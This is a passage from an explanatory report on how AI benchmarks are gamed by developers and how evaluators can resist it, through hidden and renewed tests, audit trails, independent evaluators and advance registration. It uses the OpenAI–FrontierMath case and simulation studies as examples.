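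These figures depend on how quickly the developer revises its belief. The theorem assumes that the developer's initial belief matches society's weights. The proof treats that belief as equivalent to |*F*| observations, but the theorem as printed treats it as equivalent to only one. On that reading, the guarantee disappears as soon as the developer sees a single task. The 33 rounds are therefore an illustration, not an estimate of how long a real hidden test would last.

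The developer's knowledge of the evaluator's tests does harm because the tests are too narrow. If they matched society's weights, a developer that learned them perfectly would still train for the right things, provided it didn't memorise the questions.

Showing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the score noisier. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average is about 6.3 points with 10 tasks and 2 points with 100. With 100 tasks per round, however, the bound becomes useless in the fourth round. An evaluator could publish only the score and keep the tasks secret, much as the Ladder withholds uninformative scores. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers still sees every question the evaluator sends.

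An evaluator can also keep adding tasks that its test lacks. In the model, it finds a gap in its coverage each round and moves a share *ρ* of the test's weight to tasks around that gap. It is more likely to find larger gaps. Each round multiplies the initial bias by 1 − *ρ*, so at *ρ* = 0.1 less than half of it remains after seven rounds and about a tenth after 22. Some error persists because each correction covers only part of what is missing. The developer's older observations also go out of date as the test changes.

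Truong and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for how many tasks to show, by minimising the sum of the score's variance and the bound on regret without its constant factor:

**k\* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)**

With 1,000 tasks, *ρ* = 0.1 and a standard deviation *σ* of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule recommends about two tasks per round. The standard error would then be 14 points, which is too large to rank close rivals reliably. The rule puts too little weight on precision for a competitive leaderboard, but it shows that an evaluator can reveal more of its test if it renews the test faster.

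Users' complaints, failure reports and coverage reviews can reveal gaps in testing, but building tests to fill those gaps takes longer than finding them. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

### The MMLU-Pro experiment

To see how the theory applies to realistic tasks, Truong and colleagues used the answers of 48 AI models to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They reduced the pattern of right and wrong answers to eight underlying skills and built a pool of 400 tasks. Their simulated evaluator knew of only four of the skills, which left it with 90 tasks. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of ability to divide among all eight skills, so improving one meant weakening others.

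When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer's model stayed well short of the social optimum however many tasks the evaluator used. When the evaluator drew tasks at random and kept them hidden, the model came close to the optimum if the developer knew about nearly all the skills and had enough tasks to practise on. If only one of those conditions held, most of the shortfall remained.

Truong and colleagues then simulated 200 rounds. Without new tasks, regret kept rising, and it rose faster when the evaluator showed more tasks per round. With new tasks, regret rose and then fell. The worst results came from showing many tasks and rarely updating them, which they describe as normal practice for many benchmarks.

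The experiment uses the MMLU-Pro answers only to determine how the tasks relate to one another, and takes the developer's behaviour from the theory. It therefore checks that the theory's conclusions hold in a plausible set of tasks, but it is not evidence that real developers respond to hidden tests by training more broadly. Developers may find out what an evaluator tests from its publications or former staff, or assume that next year's test will look like this year's.

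Many evaluators combine public and hidden tasks. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses this approach in systems where several participants train a shared model. According to the paper, the main difficulty is ensuring that participants can raise their hidden score only through real improvement, even after they adapt and some information leaks.

### When a hidden test measures something else

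A hidden test can also mislead if it rewards a different mix of skills from the public one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores this in a simulated market. It has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, a news outlet and 51 consumer groups, and each run covers 40 months. Six numbers describe a model's abilities in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and work as an agent. Benchmarks and consumers weight these abilities differently. Depending on the run, either language models or fixed rules make decisions for the developers, funders and regulator. Three of the four researchers also worked on *Strategic Evaluation*.

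Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs are closest to what it measures. They compared a market where all 13 benchmarks were public with one where all were private. When language models made the decisions, private tests narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When the decisions followed fixed rules instead, private tests narrowed the gap on nine benchmarks and widened it on four.

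The gap widened when the hidden version gave more credit for skills in which developers were already strong. The clinical benchmark mainly measures knowledge, but developers in the simulation develop more reasoning ability because the other benchmarks reward it. The hidden clinical test moves some weight from knowledge to reasoning. Suppose a model scores 70 in reasoning and 50 in knowledge. Moving 0.15 of the weight raises its clinical score by three points without improving the model or making its users happier. On other benchmarks, the hidden version moved credit from a strong skill to weaker ones, and the score fell.

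Secrecy by itself had no consistent effect. When the hidden tests used the same weights as the public ones, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, about as expected by chance. In the runs with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. These developers hardly changed what they built, so the simulation doesn't test the central claim of *Strategic Evaluation*. The instructions to the language models also never suggested working out the hidden weights and training for them.

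As Dave and colleagues acknowledge, such a simulation can only generate hypotheses. They set the benchmarks' weights by hand and defined satisfaction by a formula. Nobody can observe true abilities or satisfaction in a real market to check the result. More runs would reduce the role of luck but leave the assumptions unchanged. Some findings also change with those assumptions. With a different set of opening benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened in the runs with fixed rules. Counting only the consumers who care most about safety reversed the conclusion about four of the 13 benchmarks.

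The hypothesis is still useful to evaluators, who could test it by giving the public and hidden versions to models that had no chance to prepare for either. If some models do much better on one version than the other, the two probably measure different skills.

### Audit trails

Hidden tests make it harder for outsiders to check for errors. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, is mostly private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Only 12 of the remaining 338 are public, so most outsiders depend on Epoch AI to find any further mistakes.

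Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." With each score, the publisher would report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, what unstated requirements the tests contain, how it checked for leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report a separate score for that part. An audit trail helps buyers see how much of a score to believe, so developers gain less from points that buyers can't trust. Developers could still prepare for a test or exploit its scorer.

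Good audits take a lot of expert work. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, five software engineers reviewed each task it had flagged as suspicious. Publishing an audit's details can also help the next developer game the test, since a list of unstated requirements shows exactly what the faulty tests check for. An evaluator can limit this by publishing details only for retired tasks, or by letting an independent auditor inspect the tasks still in use and publish a summary.

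Some developers already publish warnings about scores or corrections to tests. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score with a warning about memorisation when it released the model in April 2026, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI lists its corrections to FrontierMath and keeps the old version available for comparison.

A developer can avoid scrutiny altogether by reporting results on its own benchmark. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for its predecessor, but disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had vetted them. Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to such benchmarks. Even under that rule, a developer that writes its own audit trail can omit details it doesn't want buyers to know.

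### Separating builders from evaluators

Developers who never see a test can't train on it or use it to choose a checkpoint. Evaluators have no reason to overlook a leak or pick favourable settings if they gain nothing from a high score. A laboratory can separate these roles internally by giving its evaluation team its own data and a manager who doesn't depend on the model's success, or it can use an outside evaluator.

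When a test is hidden from a model's builders, they learn little from the result about what went wrong. Outside evaluators also need secure access to unreleased models and enough expertise to test them well. Separating builders from evaluators fails if a developer can choose among several evaluators and publish only the most flattering report. It also becomes less effective as builders learn from each round of results, and it doesn't prevent them from training on similar tasks from elsewhere.

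Outside evaluation has gained some institutional support since 2025, mainly for safety. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member firms use outside assessments to confirm safety claims or add independence and expertise. But the firms still carry out the main risk assessments themselves and bring in outsiders only "where appropriate", so a developer can decide when it wants independent scrutiny.

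Governments have begun to set expectations for evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include nine countries and the European Union, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) to guide third-party evaluators. It is the network's first such document, according to AISI (2026). Good guidance can make outside tests more reliable, but it doesn't give evaluators access to a model that its developer won't share.

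An evaluator that developers choose and pay may lose its independence, because it has a reason to please them if it wants another contract. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before 2008, because the companies issuing bonds paid for the ratings. Dave and colleagues report that in 2025, third-party evaluators proposed minimum conditions for independent work. The conditions address access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and recusal when an evaluator has a conflict of interest.

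They also simulated an evaluator that sells developers extra submissions and early access to new benchmarks. In two runs with language models making the decisions, the gap between scores and satisfaction grew by about one point on a 100-point scale. Two runs are far too few to estimate the size of the effect, but an increase is unsurprising because the simulation counts only each developer's best submission.

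### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how a conflict of interest can arise even when the evaluator is a separate organisation. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that the public learned this only when OpenAI unveiled o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either.

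According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI had the solutions to 250 of them, and Epoch AI planned to give it only the problem statements for the other 50. Epoch AI could test any developer's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

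Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. The contract explains why the public was not told, but only partly why the contributors were not, because Epoch AI acknowledges that the agreement allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The version OpenAI later released scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test, according to BusinessGhana. That matched the lower figure OpenAI had published in December. The higher figure may have come from more computing power, a better scaffold or a different selection of problems. But outsiders had to trust OpenAI not to use its access, and its competitors had no such access. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued that a written commitment on how the data would be used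 would be worth more than a verbal one, because breaking it would carry a greater legal risk.

The 50 problems without solutions are a useful but limited check. If a model scored around 25% on both these 50 and the other 250, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of nearly 7 points, so only a large advantage from having the solutions would be detectable. A developer with the problem statements could also pay mathematicians to solve them, or train on similar problems.

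Epoch AI promised to disclose future sponsorship and data access in advance, and its current FrontierMath page states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Disclosure lets readers allow for the conflict of interest but leaves the unequal access in place. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer project that avoids leaked solutions by using mathematical questions nobody has solved, with a computer to check proposed answers. This works only for questions whose answers a computer can verify, and the test can't rank models that solve none of them, because they all get the same score.

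### Registering entries and reporting every variant

Even an honest, independent evaluator can receive a model that its developer picked for a lucky score. In the earlier example, the best of 27 equally good variants scored two points above their average when the noise was one point. *Advance registration* removes this advantage by requiring the developer to name the model, its settings and the benchmarks before seeing any results, and then to publish all the results. This also stops the developer from dropping a benchmark on which the model did badly.

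Registration works only with a hidden test. If the questions are public, a developer can run the benchmark privately on all 27 variants and then register only the one that scores highest. Someone who controls several accounts or companies could also register many entries and promote only the best. Honest developers also need a way to correct mistakes. If a faulty connection causes half of a model's answers to fail, the developer should be able to repeat the test, but both results should stay on the record.

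Arena takes a small step in this direction by requiring the released model to match the tested one, but a developer can still try many variants before choosing one.

A leaderboard that allows many private attempts can report the score of every attempt. Readers can then correct for luck, which they can't do from the winning score alone. For instance, if they know that half the variation between the scores is noise, they can discount half of the winner's lead over the average.

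Full reporting may reveal a developer's unreleased products and failed experiments to its rivals, which could discourage it from testing in public. A leaderboard could avoid most of this problem by publishing only the number of variants and the spread of their scores, which are enough for the calculation. It would also have to stop developers from submitting variants under other names to hide them. It can't count tests that developers run on their own copies of a public benchmark. Arena's "preliminary" label shows that a developer tested the model privately, but not how many variants the developer tried.
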